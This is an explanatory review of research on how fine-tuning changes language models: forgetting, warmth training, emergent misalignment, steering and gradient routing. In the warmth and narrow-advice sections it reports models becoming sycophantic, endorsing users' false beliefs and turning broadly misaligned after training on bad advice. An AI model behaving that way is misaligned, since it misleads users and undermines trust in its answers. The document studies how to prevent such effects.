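Training a model on a new task can make it less safe and worse at many other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then measured how accuracy changed on untrained tasks, including two safety tests. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the trained task with no noticeable drop on the others, on average. Supervised fine-tuning caused larger drops, even when the gain was similar.

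Fine-tuning seemed to involve a trade-off. With a high learning rate the model learned the task and forgot a lot, and with a lower rate it forgot less but never reached the same accuracy on the task, even after ten passes instead of two. A researcher who had tried only fine-tuning might have concluded that the new skill and the old ones were antagonistic. Reinforcement learning reached a comparable or better result on the new task with much less forgetting, so most of the loss belonged to the method. (Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers did produce a bigger gain in instruction following, but the drop elsewhere was bigger too.)

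In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this more carefully by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method achieved. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Again, reinforcement learning improved the new skill and barely changed performance on older tasks.

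They explain this by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities p and q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)]

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. To study it, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer to an image of an even digit. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1 and the odd digits 0.4 in total. Rewarding any even answer can lead to probabilities of 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "8", which keeps their original ratio. The KL divergence of the new answers from the old is then 0.51. If the training labels always say "8", it is 2.30. Both solutions are fully accurate, but the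 second changes the network's answers much more.

Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less than supervised fine-tuning does, because it trains on-policy, on the model's own answers, and can only reinforce answers the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

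- In the digit experiment, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, for both training methods. In the language models it accounted for 71%.
- Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34–58%, and measures of how much the activations had changed for 52–55%.
- Fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, with the new skill intact.
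- Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers but took its examples from elsewhere forgot about as much as fine-tuning.

The third result is the most persuasive, because the researchers changed the supposed cause directly. Its link to theory is weaker, because their theorem concerns the divergence of the new model from the old, KL(new‖old), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old‖new). The difference matters little in the digit experiment, where KL(new‖old) accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting.

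One of Chen and colleagues' results is harder to fit into this account. Models fine-tuned on correct answers that the original model had written still forgot more than models trained by reinforcement learning. According to Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, sampling from the original model and keeping only the correct answers should give the target with the smallest divergence. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample raises the probability of those particular answers, which moves the model away from the intended target. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that generating new answers at the start of each pass could reduce forgetting substantially.

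Developers usually penalise divergence from the original model during reinforcement learning, but both teams reject this as the reason reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, and Chen and colleagues got a similar balance of gains and losses in nearly every case when they removed it.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a model whose probabilities form either one peak or two separate ones. The single-peaked model had to move its peak to learn a new task, so it lost most of its overlap with the old task, 0.64 with the equivalent of fine-tuning and 0.70 with the equivalent of reinforcement learning. With two peaks, the equivalent of reinforcement learning could move one and leave the other largely in place, while the equivalent of fine-tuning still reduced the overlap by 0.12. Whether a gain requires a loss can therefore depend on whether the model already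 represents the two tasks separately.

On-policy training avoids changes that the new task does not require, but the model still learns whatever the reward or the teacher reinforces. Askin and colleagues found that student models readily picked up a teacher's misalignment through on-policy distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain why a larger divergence on the new task damages old skills, or establish whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

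### Training for warmth

Developers increasingly train models to sound warm and friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, asked whether this training affects the content of responses as well as their style. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving the content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses.

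The models became warmer within two passes through the data and made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question.

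Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks that make general forgetting an unlikely cause. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop of 8.6 points in the smallest model's knowledge score. The strongest evidence is that three models fine-tuned on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct style, did not show the same decline. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

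Correlated data could still explain the result. GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while making the answers warmer, in which case the models learned inaccuracy directly from the training data. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. However, instructing the original models to be warm also increased errors, though less and not as consistently. Those models had not been trained on the rewritten answers, so they must have already associated warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this association comes from human conversation, where people often tell white lies to be kind. If so, this is another case of a model linking properties that appeared together in earlier data.

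The experiments do not show that a model must lose accuracy to gain warmth. For almost any factual question, a person could write an answer that is both warm and correct, so a capable enough model should be able to do the same. The training did not reward accuracy in difficult conversations, so nothing seems to have counteracted the side effect. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. If either method brought errors back to their original level without reducing warmth, the loss of accuracy would have been avoidable, but they leave open whether either would.

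### Narrow and general solutions

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice often learns something broader than giving bad medical advice, although in principle it could learn only that. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues describe fine-tuning nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Training on any of the three datasets made every model broadly misaligned. After the sports training, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport.

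Training may lead to the general solution rather than the narrow one because the general solution requires a smaller change. In the two-weight model, the general solution (1, 0) has length 1 and the narrow solution (1, −0.75) has length 1.25. The narrow solution is also less stable. If later training uses only the first input and includes weight decay, the second weight shrinks because the loss on that input does not counteract the decay, and the side effect returns.

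Developers can favour a narrow solution by adding a penalty for changes on unrelated prompts:

total loss = loss on the narrow task + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other prompts

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model learns the narrow task as well as before and its other answers stay the same, the broad change was not necessary for learning the task. If learning the task always makes the model's other answers diverge more, that is some evidence of antagonism, though a badly chosen penalty could also interfere with learning.

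Earlier experiments provide some evidence that narrow solutions exist. Liu and colleagues penalised a trait's direction, and Orgad and colleagues pruned before fine-tuning. Both methods limited the spread while preserving most of the trained skill. This suggests that the skill doesn't require broad changes, even if they are the easier default.

### Few directions, and the choice of optimiser

An update concentrated in few directions gives the network less opportunity to change behaviours separately. The most concentrated kind is a rank-1 adapter, which adds to a layer's output

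s × b × (a · x)

where x is the layer's input, a and b are trained lists of numbers and s is a fixed scale. Whatever the prompt, the adapter can only move the output forwards or backwards along the single direction b. The prompt determines how far.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that a single adapter of this kind, in one of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, was enough to cause emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after the sports training, 16% after the medical training and 21.5% after the financial training. Over 99.5% of answers remained coherent, so the adapter had not simply damaged the model. However, a fair comparison with broader updates would also require measuring how well the model learned the narrow advice, which coherence does not show.

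The same team also produced the effect by training all the weights, so it does not require concentrating the change in a few of them. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model reached 36% after one pass through the data, although a Gemma model needed three passes to reach 10%. In subliminal learning, by contrast, Nief and colleagues found that preferences stopped transferring when they trained all the weights. This may be because a student model can fit a list of numbers in many ways that do not involve its teacher's favourite animal, whereas harmful advice is closely tied to a general feature the model already has.

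The concentration of weight changes does not explain forgetting either. An earlier study had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision number format, which rounds small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the model performed just as well, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights. Both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning changed the weights in as many independent directions as possible.

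The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also change the size of side effects. In the two-weight model, suppose a training step raises the output for the input (1, 0.1). A plain gradient step changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1, so the output for (0, 1) rises about a tenth as much as the trained output. Adam's first step changes every weight by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient, so the output for (0, 1) rises 91% as much as the trained output, which makes the side effect about nine times as large for the same gain.

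Adam's side effect is sometimes smaller than the plain step's. For the input (1, −1), the plain step produces a side effect 89% as large as the gain, while Adam's first step produces none. The optimiser determines which outputs move together, so no optimiser has the smallest side effect for every pair of behaviours. In a comparison on a real model, each run should stop at the same level of skill, because an optimiser that learns faster might otherwise appear to have broader effects.

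### Steering during training

Developers can also intervene on a trait's direction during training. Preventative steering, for example, adds the unwanted persona's direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. This can remove the training pressure to learn the persona. Suppose the training answers become most probable when activations move by 1 along the persona's direction. If the developer supplies that movement, the weights don't need to produce it, and the model should behave much as before once the developer stops. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses an instruction instead of a direction.

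If the trained skill depends on the persona, it might disappear when the developer removes the added steering direction. A fair test therefore measures the skill after the removal. If the model keeps the skill without the persona, the two are separable.

Removing the persona's directions during training can leave the model without the skill, as it did in the persona-subspace experiment described earlier. This may be antagonism, since the narrow task there was itself a form of misbehaviour. But removal also takes away whatever else those directions carry, and the model may have needed some of it. Adding a fixed amount along the direction preserves differences between prompts, so it could affect the skill quite differently.

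A developer might instead build steering into a model's weights before someone else fine-tunes it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested how well such edits last in five models. Ordinary fine-tuning could undo much of the steered behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact, which suggests that training works around the edit. More of the behaviour disappeared when the training pushed against it more strongly. Steering built in before fine-tuning is therefore most reliable when the new task does not oppose it.

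### Gradient routing

All these methods try to limit a change after the network has learned its weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead controls where the network learns each behaviour. The network computes its answers as usual, but during training a mask multiplies the gradients by numbers chosen for each example. A mask of 0 prevents the example from changing the weights that feed into a given activation, and a mask of 1 allows the change.

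For example, training on a harmful passage might normally change two groups of weights by 0.4 and 0.3. With a mask of 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, only the second group changes. If the developer does this for every harmful passage, the harmful ability should collect in the second group, which the developer can later delete.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They sent the gradients for the digits 0–4 to one half of the numbers and those for 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty that favours sparse activity. The full network reconstructed all the digits well. A separate network given only the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same blurred image for every digit from 0 to 4. Without routing, a network trained on one set of digits could also reconstruct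 the other fairly well, so routing separated two skills that normally share a great deal.

They then trained a language model with 28 million weights on children's stories, a fifth of which were about trees and forests. They added extra neurons to some layers and directed what the model learned from selected words in the forest stories mainly to those neurons. Deleting the neurons removed much of the model's ability to write such stories. It also damaged the rest of the model somewhat, so they repaired it with a very small amount of training on other stories. The method also worked in a model with 700 million weights.

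Routing can also affect unlabelled examples, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to a single activation in another model, related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with that activation too. This is probably because once one part of the network has learned a feature, it reduces the error on similar examples, so other parts have less pressure to learn it. Absorption gives routing an advantage over data filtering, which misses every harmful example without a label. When labels were incomplete, routing removed the unwanted ability better than filtering did.

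Routing is harder to apply to a byproduct of capability training because it needs at least some examples of the behaviour, and a set of mathematics problems contains no examples of deception or of refusing to stop. Routing everything the model learns from mathematics into one region would not help, since deleting that region would remove the gain along with the side effect. A developer would first have to discover the disposition and collect examples of it, and could then route those examples to a separate region while continuing to train the model on mathematics. If deleting that region removed the disposition but not the mathematical ability, the two would be separable.
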